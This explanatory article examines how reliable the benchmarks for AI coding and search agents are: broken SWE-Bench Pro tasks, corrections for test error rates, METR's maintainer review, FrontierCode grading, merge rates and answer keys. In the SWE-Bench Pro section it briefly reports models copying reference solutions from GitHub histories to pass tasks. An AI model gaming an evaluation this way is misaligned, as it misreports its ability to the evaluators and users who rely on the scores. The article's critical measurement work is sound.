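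OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the task, its tests and the human fix before they saw the automated analysis. The reviewers looked for four main flaws:

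- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify, as in the pylint task.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer, as in the SymPy task.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches pass.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or direct the agent towards the wrong behaviour. In a task that The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes, the instructions call for one space and the test expects two.

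The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI summarised these results as about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The two groups disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the most common flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected.

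Automated audits also need checking, because an auditor can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a benchmark for auditors in which counting every flagged task as a success overstates by up to 54 percentage points the share of known defects they detect.

### What a score of 80.3 percent can mean

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If exactly 30 percent of the tasks are broken and the verdicts on the rest are correct, a model that scores 80.3 percent could have passed anywhere from 72 to 100 percent of the sound tasks. The rate is 72 percent if the model passed every broken task, because the other 50.3 points must come from the 70 percent of tasks that are sound. It is 100 percent if the model passed only about a third of the broken ones.

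The rise in scores is more informative than their level. Broken tasks can account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained, so at least 27 points came from sound tasks. Those 27 points may not all reflect greater ability, because some models copied the answers. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June after models copied solutions from projects' version histories. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

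A score of 80.3 percent does not establish that the model would solve four in five comparable issues at work, or that it is better than a rival that scores 78 percent. The model's failures could all be on broken tasks, so they may not reflect its ability. The score also does not measure whether maintainers would merge the patches, which the evaluation group METR and the benchmark FrontierCode examine directly. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be especially useful because it would replace the range from 72 to 100 percent with a measurement.

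Dan and colleagues have since tried to repair the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it, and the project changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. For 223 of those 480, the only specific change was to files used in grading, so 480 isn't a count of tasks that had given wrong verdicts. In 119 repaired tasks, the instructions had left out something that the tests required. To check an edited instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix wrote a solution from the text alone. The edit stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

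The repaired version has 642 tasks, and in each one the human fix passes the tests and an empty patch fails them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the tasks, and the lowest-scoring of 11 systems solves 87.2 percent. These scores suggest that flaws in the old tasks caused many of the failures on the old version. The scores may be too high, however, because the repair did more to correct overly strict tests than weak ones. The engineers discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests but generally didn't write new tests. In a sample of 150 tasks from the old version, SWE-ABS had found 97 in which stronger tests rejected at least one patch that passed the original tests.

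### Recovering the success rate from the pass rate

With estimates of both error rates, one can correct a pass rate for them. Let p be the share of patches that are right, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. The earlier formula for the pass rate then reads:

observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If 60 percent of patches are right (p = 0.6), and the tests pass 20 percent of wrong patches (a = 0.2) and fail 10 percent of right ones (b = 0.1), then right patches contribute 0.54 to the pass rate and wrong ones 0.08, for a total of 0.62. That is only two points above the true share of right patches, even though the tests misjudge 14 percent of all patches.

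Solving for p gives:

p = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here the formula gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.6. It works when a and b add up to less than 1, meaning that the tests accept right patches more often than wrong ones. The result is sensitive to the estimates of a and b. If a were 0.3, the same pass rate of 0.62 would imply a success rate of 53 percent instead of 60 percent.

Test errors also shrink the gaps between agents' scores, by the factor in the denominator. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, two agents whose true success rates are 10 points apart will score only 7 points apart. This assumes that the tests have the same error rates for both agents, which is often untrue. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS lowered the scores of the top 30 agents by 10.6 to 18.4 points each, so subtracting the same amount from every score would produce the wrong ranking.

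The false-positive rate a in the formula is the share of *wrong patches* that pass. The 19.78 percent in SWE-ABS is easy to mistake for a, but it is the share of *passing patches* that are wrong, which equals (1 − p)a divided by the observed pass rate. In the example above, a is 20 percent, but only 0.08 / 0.62, or 13 percent, of the passing patches are wrong.

For the top agent in SWE-ABS, the difference is large. The agent passed the original tests on 78.8 of every 100 tasks, and the stronger tests rejected 16.6 of those 78.8 patches. If the stronger tests are correct and the original tests never rejected a right patch, the agent solved 62.2 tasks and got 37.8 wrong. The original tests accepted 16.6 of the 37.8 wrong patches, so a is 44 percent. If the original tests instead rejected a tenth of the right patches, a rises to 54 percent. Mistakenly using 19.78 percent for a, with b = 0, would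 give a success rate of about 74 percent instead of 62.

### Scoring tests on both kinds of error

A test suite can always reject more wrong patches by being stricter, but it may then reject correct ones too, so it makes sense to measure both errors together. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tests that agents write while working to decide whether a patch is finished.

The benchmark has 619 tasks with 27,749 right and 54,830 wrong patches, collected from many models. An agent writes a test suite for each issue, and the benchmark runs the suite on the faulty program, on the human fix and on every collected patch. To count as fully valid, a suite must fail on the faulty program, pass on the human fix, accept every right patch and reject every wrong one. The best agent, GPT-5.6-sol, managed this on 9.21 percent of tasks, although its tests distinguished the faulty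 program from the human fix on 59.29 percent. (The standard is demanding. A typical task has over a hundred patches, and one misjudgement is enough to fail.)

On average, GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57 percent of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20 percent of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.12 percent of the wrong patches and accepted 76.47 percent of the right ones. If an agent were right 60 percent of the time, and any wrong patch the tests failed to reject counted as a pass, its pass rate would be about 35 percent on GPT-5.6-sol's tests and about 56 percent on Claude Opus 4.8's. About 13 percent of the patches that passed GPT-5.6-sol's tests would be wrong, compared with 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.6-sol's tests would suit a developer who has a hundred candidate patches and can lose half of the good ones, but they would be a bad choice for estimating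 how often the agent succeeds.

Lu and colleagues used the official tests to decide which patches are right. They first removed tasks whose tests seemed weak or tied to one implementation, but some doubtful verdicts remain. In one task, the web server Caddy crashed at startup if its configuration listed several default addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.6-sol's tests didn't check the order and accepted a patch that the official tests reject. The benchmark counts this as a mistake by GPT-5.6-sol, but the official tests may be too strict.

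## Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

Stronger tests catch more patches that behave wrongly, but a maintainer can also reject a patch that behaves correctly. For example, no test of the date parser's output would reveal that the agent had duplicated an existing function. Measuring how often maintainers would reject passing patches requires either showing them the patches, as METR did in a study published in March 2026, or turning their standards into a checker, as the company Cognition did with its benchmark FrontierCode.

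### METR's maintainer study

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before.

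METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. A maintainer then reviewed it on GitHub, as in normal work, and accepted it or requested changes. Maintainers also gave their main reason for each rejection and estimated how much progress the patch had made towards being mergeable. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. Because several models had attempted the same task, METR sent out the patches in waves, with each task appearing at most once per wave. Maintainers were no harsher or more lenient in later waves.

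The main analysis covers only AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject all the others.

### The human patches as a baseline

The maintainers accepted about 68 percent of the human patches. METR treats this as the highest score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides the models' scores by it. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50 percent. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

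This is the earlier formula for recovering a success rate, with the maintainer as the checker. METR in effect sets the false-negative rate to 32 percent and the false-positive rate to zero. If maintainers also accepted one in ten bad patches, a raw score of 34 percent would mean a success rate of about 41 percent instead of 50.

The maintainers' scores averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. Together the two gaps imply that the tests passed about 58 percent of the models' patches and the maintainers accepted about 23 percent, which the adjustment raises to 33. Maintainers accepted roughly 39 percent of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68 percent of the human ones. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches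 even after the adjustment, though the averages suggest a little over 40 percent.

The baseline itself is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 54 to 80 percent, so a raw score of 34 percent could become anything from about 43 to 63 percent. METR's error margins leave this out. The gap is too large to vanish within that range, though, and it appears in all three projects: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. (Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the last figure may reflect an unusually strict reviewer.)

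METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores under it were still roughly half their test scores.

The gap can also be expressed in terms of the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and 8 minutes if it means maintainers would accept the code. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time.

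### Why they rejected patches

Maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false positives of the tests, like the ones that SWE-ABS and TestJack looked for. Better tests could have caught these patches, but not most of the ones with quality problems.

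The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

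The Opus 4 case shows how a benchmark score can rise while the number of usable patches stays almost the same. METR also found that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls the evidence on this trend weak, which seems right. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

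### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after receiving comments. Many of the quality problems look easy to fix once someone points them out. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting would have helped. The study measures how often an agent's first version was acceptable, which matters to a maintainer who has to write the comments.

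The reviews were also somewhat artificial. Maintainers had no automated checks to run, because the old versions of the projects no longer supported them, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But maintainers could have recognised some of the human patches from the project's history. If this made them accept more human patches, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

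The patches were also small. The human ones changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR comparison that used much harder tasks. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Current models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but METR's results don't show what share of current models' patches maintainers would accept.

### One rejected task in 27

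METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch in only one task, or 3.7 percent. The assumption seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the tasks it examined.

The samples are very different. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which are more likely to have unfair tests. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check on three projects, and were not chosen at random.

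The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether a particular rejected patch was good enough to merge. OpenAI therefore counts a task with an unfair test as flawed even if every patch that failed the test was also wrong for another reason. METR's reviewers turn down a third of human patches, so they will also turn down some AI patches that fix the bug, and METR's count will miss some cases where the tests wrongly rejected a working patch.

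METR found one false negative in 27 cases, a rate of 3.7 percent, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent. Correcting for the tests' false negatives would raise the maintainers' average adjusted score by about 2 points at the lower rate. At the higher rate, it would add about 12 points and close half of the gap with the test score. METR's main result probably holds, but its estimate of false negatives is too imprecise to show that SWE-bench Verified's tests are fair.

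### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Asking maintainers to review every patch is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. FrontierCode is an attempt to record their standards once. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The first version had 150 tasks, with descriptions about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to infer what the maintainer wants from the code and the project's guidelines.

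Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. The others cover qualities, such as readability, that a maintainer would like but might not require. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

The benchmark also has a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker, which differs from the score. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Three attempts clear the blockers and earn 90, 80 and 70 percent of the points, while the other two each fail a blocker and earn zero. The pass rate is 60 percent, but the score, which averages all five attempts, is 48 percent. A score of 48 percent therefore means that, by the benchmark's own criteria, maintainers would merge at least 48 percent of the patches.

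Hidden tests check what the code does, much as in SWE-bench, and ordinary commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules. The remaining methods deal with things that such tests miss or get wrong:

- The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail.
- Limits on scope restrict which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also check that a change stays within, say, one function.
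- When a task allows many designs, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording in the agent's solution before the tests run.
- An LLM judge reads the patch and grades its style and design against written instructions.

The date parser shows why the agent's tests should fail on the old code. A test that uses 04/04/2026 passes before and after the fix, since both readings give 4 April, so it would not catch the bug if the bug returned. A test that requires 03/04/2026 to be read as 3 April fails on the old parser. A good test must also require the correct date, because one that requires 5 May for the same text would fail on the old parser too.

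Adapting the tests helps with cases like the pylint task, because the model can change the function name the test requires and leave the rest alone. But it may change too much and let a wrong patch pass. The LLM judge may also accept a wrong patch, and its verdicts can only be checked against a maintainer's opinion.

To find weak criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it doesn't fail, then writes four more of varying quality to see whether their scores spread out. Cognition's agent Devin looks for further loopholes, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task.

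### The logging example

One of the tasks comes from a C++ project for working with JSON schemas, which describe the permitted structure of data. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that adds the word "warning" to a message and prints it to standard error, the channel that programs use for problems. It then has to use this function wherever the project prints a warning. The difficulty is in warnings that run over several lines. In simplified form, with other messages:

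```cpp
// What the maintainer wants
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Keep a copy of the schema.\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 consistently did
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Keep a copy of the schema.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to standard error (`std::cerr` in C++), so no test of the output can distinguish them. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a log file, the second version will send the first line of each warning to the file and the rest to the screen. One of the blockers requires the first version, so Claude Opus 4.8's patch scores zero.

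The maintainer's objection is reasonable, because such a function exists to let people change how warnings are handled in one place. But a score of zero is harsh, since in a real review the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the contributor would fix the lines in a few minutes. The criterion also comes close to the kind of hidden requirement that OpenAI's auditors objected to. One could argue that a good engineer would infer it from the purpose of the task, but engineers would disagree about that.

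### Who runs the benchmark

Cognition sells Devin and trains its own models for it, so it has an interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises that one of these models scored within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a much lower cost.

The original announcement also states its main accuracy claim carelessly. Lu and colleagues first say that FrontierCode has an 81 percent lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Later they give the same figure for the reduction in all misclassifications, including false negatives, compared with "other leading benchmarks". Both statements could be true, but only by coincidence. The difference matters because a benchmark can reduce its false positives just by being stricter, and FrontierCode is very strict. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which is sensible but means outsiders can't recount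 the errors.

Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reports the level with the best average. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to attempts that consulted a source containing the solution, a practice that had inflated scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks of the first version, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50.

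### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43 percent more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the task describes a bug that also exists in a parallel piece of code, the agent should find and fix both.

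Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the FrontierCode results from Anthropic's comparison, which added two models to Cognition's list:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Source for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1 | Anthropic |
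| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | Cognition |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | Cognition |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 41.1 | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | Cognition |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | Cognition |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | Cognition |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | Cognition |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | Cognition |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | Cognition |

The scores of the eight models tested on both versions spanned 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0. Cognition's own SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight, which is some evidence against favouritism. The drop may also mean that SWE-2's training suited the older tasks particularly well.

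The table compares models at different effort settings, with Fable 5.2 at Xhigh and Gemini 4 Carbon at Medium. More effort doesn't always raise scores. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at its maximum setting and scored lower than at Xhigh. At the High setting, it cost $6.72 and scored about as well as Opus 5.5, which cost $12.82.

Even the best model scores far below the top of the scale, partly because the tasks are larger and partly because the standards are stricter. The scores don't separate the two effects.

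### Whether merging is a sound measure

METR and FrontierCode both assess whether a maintainer would accept the code, while real projects provide many actual decisions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects merged 83.8 percent of 567 pull requests written with agents and 91.0 percent of 567 written by people.

That gap is 7 points, compared with 29 in METR's study, where maintainers accepted 39 percent of passing AI patches and 68 percent of human ones. The results are compatible because in real projects a person usually decides whether an agent's work is worth submitting, and can ask for changes before and after submitting it. The tasks also differ, as the agents did more refactoring, documentation and tests, which may be easier to get accepted than bug fixes.

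A merge also doesn't require a reviewer. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026, in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. In 44.3 percent of them, no person other than the author had left a review. The figures by agent show why that matters:

| Agent | Pull requests merged (%) | Merged ones with a human reviewer (%) |
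|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5 | 33.3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.1 | 38.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | 80.5 | 78.3 |
| Cursor | 66.4 | 87.5 |
| Devin | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Jules | 43.3 | 37.5 |

Someone who ranked agents by merge rate would put Claude Code well ahead of Cursor. But two thirds of the merged Claude Code pull requests had no independent reviewer, and the median one went in after 25 minutes. Cursor's took over four hours, and a reviewer had looked at nearly all of them. The two merge rates measure different things. (The review figures are rough, since 230 pull requests leave only about 40 per agent.)

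*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, averaged over projects, 34.5 percent of agent pull requests and 30.5 percent of human ones were merged with no human review. How bad this looks depends on the role of the person who gave the agent its task. The paper reports that independent review has become more common if the agent is the author and this person is an independent reviewer, but has declined sharply if the agent is a tool and the person is approving their own work.

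Counts of reviewed pull requests also include those reviewed only by other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71 percent of agent pull requests received some review, but 58 percent of those were reviewed only by agents. So about 30 percent of all agent pull requests had a recorded review by a person, though people may have read the code in others without leaving a comment.

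Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 353 rejected agent pull requests. Only 35.7 percent showed signs of a technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 31.2 percent were duplicates, had gone stale or had closed for other workflow reasons, and for the remaining 33.1 percent there was too little evidence to determine the cause. Counting every rejection as a technical failure could therefore overstate the number of such failures almost threefold. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another study in which most rejected agent pull requests closed without any comments on the code.

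The merged code isn't always the agent's, either. Of 49 merged Copilot pull requests in the same inspection, reviewers had added their own commits to 16 before merging, and in 13 more the agent had revised its work after feedback. A merge rate counts these the same as patches merged unchanged, and it leaves out the reviewers' time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code.

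GitHub's measurement tool for automated workflows is meant to separate some of these cases. *Outcomes* defines a pull request as accepted when it has been merged, and marks it as "zero-touch" if no person visibly commented on it, reviewed it or changed it afterwards. The "zero-touch" label identifies merges that needed no human repair, but it can't distinguish a patch good enough to merge at once from one that nobody read. GitHub describes each evaluation as a snapshot and says that the tool isn't meant to estimate a workflow's full business value.

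Even careful review can miss problems, because it happens before the code has been used much. When building FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition found enough problems in merged code that it now departs from the project's own solution in 80 percent of tasks. Some of those changes may only reflect how Cognition framed the task. But in one case an agent found a security vulnerability in code that the maintainers had accepted, and the merge rates above would count that code as a success. They would also count a patch that the project later reverted, because a reverted pull request keeps its merged status on GitHub. Tracking reverts and later repairs over several months would catch some of these cases.

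## Checking retrieval and short answers

An agent doing a lookup has to find the right document, read the right part of it and give the right answer. People call each of these "success", which complicates checking. A lookup ought still to be easier to judge than a patch, because a checker can compare a name, a date or a number with an answer key.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, a paper on training search agents, use an example question that asks for a film's release year. It identifies three of the film's actors only by other roles: Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in *The Italian Job* of 1969. They are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, the film is *The Dark Knight Rises*, and the answer is 2012. An evaluator can check three things about an agent's attempt:

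- Whether the search returned the right documents. This check needs the list of results and a list of relevant documents.
- Whether the agent read the right passage. This check needs the text that reached the model and the location of the evidence in each document.
- Whether the agent gave the right answer. This check needs only the answer and a key.

An agent can pass a retrieval check and still fail the answer check. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes questions from the BrowseComp benchmark and gives every agent the same fixed collection of web pages to search. To save money, its search tool shows only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each page. For 13.5 percent of the questions, the answer appears only after that point in every page that contains it, so an agent can retrieve the right page and never see the answer. When the model gpt-4.1 could also open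 whole pages, its accuracy rose from 35.42 to 43.61 percent.

An agent can also retrieve the right passage and still answer wrongly. Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, tested a search system on company filings. For questions about a single figure, the system retrieved the evidence about 98 percent of the time but gave the right answer only 79 percent of the time. On BrowseComp-Plus, most failures happen during retrieval. gpt-4.1 answered 93.49 percent of the questions correctly when it was given every page that annotators had labelled as evidence, but 14.58 percent when it had to search for the pages with BM25, an older method that matches keywords.

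### Scoring a list of results

Suppose a search for the film question returns ten pages. The collection has three relevant pages, one filmography for each actor, and they come up in positions 2 (Hardy), 5 (Oldman) and 9 (Caine). The common measures look at the first k results:

- **Hit at k** is 1 if at least one relevant document is among the first k results, and 0 otherwise.
- **Recall at k** is the share of all relevant documents that are among the first k results.
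- **Precision at k** is the share of the first k results that are relevant.

| | First 5 results | First 10 results |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit** | 1 | 1 |
| **Recall** | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1 |
| **Precision** | 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

An agent that reads only the first five results gets a hit but can't settle the question, because Hardy and Oldman also appeared together in *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011). Recall is a better measure here than the binary hit, which suits questions that any one relevant page can answer, because the agent needs all three pages. Precision matters too, since irrelevant pages cost money to read and may mislead the agent, but its maximum depends on how many relevant pages exist. With only three, precision at 10 can't exceed 0.3.

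These measures ignore the order within the first k results. A common measure that does take order into account is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. A relevant document in position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, so a document in first place earns 1 point and one in third place earns half a point. The total is then divided by the highest total possible, which here requires the relevant pages to be in positions 1, 2 and 3:

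- Points earned: 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂6 + 1/log₂10 = 0.63 + 0.39 + 0.30 = 1.32
- Highest possible: 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13
- nDCG at 10: 1.32 / 2.13 = 0.62

If the three pages were in positions 8, 9 and 10, recall and precision at 10 would stay the same, but nDCG would fall to 0.42. Position matters in BrowseComp-Plus because the search tool returns only five results at a time.

Recall can cover a single search or an agent's whole run, and the two figures can differ widely. When Chen, Ma and colleagues entered each full BrowseComp-Plus question as one search, the best method found 14.5 percent of the evidence pages in its first five results. GPT-5 used the same method but wrote its own queries, about 22 per question, and found 79 percent of the evidence pages.

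### Good documents that nobody judged

All these measures need a list of relevant documents. People can't read every page for every question, so the list is usually incomplete, and the standard practice is to count unjudged pages as irrelevant. Suppose the first result for the film question is an unjudged encyclopedia article on *The Dark Knight Rises* that lists the whole cast. It counts as a miss, although it answers the question better than any of the filmographies. Adding it to the list of relevant pages would raise nDCG at 10 from 0.62 to 0.91.

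Chen, Ma and colleagues added unjudged pages to their collection, enlarging it from 100,195 pages to about 9.8 million. (This is nearly a hundredfold increase, though they describe it as tenfold.) Recall at 5 for the best search method then fell from 14.5 to 11.6 percent. This doesn't prove that the results got worse, because some of the new pages that displaced the labelled ones may have been just as useful. Answer accuracy is better evidence, and with the same search method it fell from 10.36 to 7.11 percent for the model Qwen3-32B, so many of the new pages were probably distractions.

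Labels can also require more pages than an agent needs. In BrowseComp-Plus, several pages often contain the same answer, and any one of them is enough. On a sample of 100 questions, Chen, Bilal and colleagues scored the same answers from their system in two ways. Recall was 44 percent when the system had to find every copy and 80 percent when it had to find only one.

Incomplete labels become a bigger problem as collections grow. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus that searches about 553 million documents. It includes only questions for which automatic verification, an independent agent and human reviewers all confirm that the new collection supports every step of the reasoning. These checks show that each question is answerable, but they can't identify every other document that would have helped.

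### How the questions are built

Benchmarks with short answers avoid some of these difficulties by grading only the answer. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and BrowseComp-Plus uses 830 of them. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has 466 questions, some with an attached image, spreadsheet or other file.

A hard question of this kind usually combines several clues that are weak on their own. *Bathys* describes how to generate such questions for training:

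1. Choose the target and its answer, such as *The Dark Knight Rises* and 2012.
2. Find three or four things connected to the target, such as actors in the film. Let C₁ be the set of films with the first actor, C₂ the set with the second, and so on. The sets must have only the target in common, while any two of them must share films with at least two different release years.
3. Replace the names with indirect descriptions, so that "Tom Hardy" becomes the actor who played Ivan Locke.
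4. Have one agent attempt the question repeatedly to see whether it is hard enough, and have another look for rival answers.

The condition on pairs in step 2 prevents shortcuts. If Hardy and Oldman had made only one film together, an agent could ignore the clue about Caine.

People can write such questions too. For *K-BROWSECOMP*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had native Korean speakers write 300 questions, each with at least four constraints or steps. Some give parallel constraints, like the film question. One asks for a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a five-character title and contains the Korean for "it's okay" seven times in its lyrics. Others form a chain. One refers to a poem discussed in question 29 of a mock university entrance exam and asks for the thirteenth poem in that poet's tenth collection. The agent must identify the poet before it can look for the collection.

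*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has more straightforward questions. One asks how many people took part in a clinical trial on acne patients between January and May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90.

### Matching an answer to the key

GAIA uses a program to compare answers with the key. Agents are instructed to give a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, with no articles, abbreviations or units unless the question requires them. The program removes some differences in format, depending on the type of answer, and then requires an almost exact match. Checking for specific wording can reject a correct answer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how models handle outdated facts, the program looked for the key's wording in the answer and rejected "goalie" because the key was "goaltender".

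BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus use an LLM judge instead. The judge receives the question, the agent's response and the correct answer, then extracts the agent's final answer and decides whether it matches the correct one. BrowseComp-Plus instructs the judge not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the task simple, and judges seem to do it well. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 verdicts from four search benchmarks and disagreed with only one.

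The judge can only be as accurate as the answer key, however. Zhao and colleagues also audited 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions with a method that splits each question into its separate requirements and looks for evidence that the answer meets each one. They found ten errors, including keys that didn't meet a requirement and questions with several valid answers. Because the sample is small, the share of faulty questions could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 percent. Even so, faulty keys are evidently a bigger problem here than faulty matching. Fourteen annotators had missed these errors in an earlier check of the benchmark, on which they spent over 400 hours.

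### When a second answer is valid

Question writers often start from the answer, so they know that it fits the clues, but they can't check whether any other person, film or book fits too. *Bathys* reports a BrowseComp question about an actor born in the 1950s, whose father was born in the 1920s and married in the 1940s. The actor went to a school founded in the 1940s, married between 1975 and 1985, and had two children as of 2023. (The ranges in the original question are worded slightly more strictly.) The answer key lists Rishi Kapoor. Matthew Modine also fits, because he attended the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, founded in 1949, and the question isn't limited to a particular kind of school. A judge that follows its instructions will still mark Modine wrong.

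*Bathys* lists seven other questions where the authors accepted an answer that differed from the key. Some of these keys were misspelled, such as "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato. Counting all eight answers as right adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the paper's own score, but the rival scores in its comparison may not have been adjusted in the same way.

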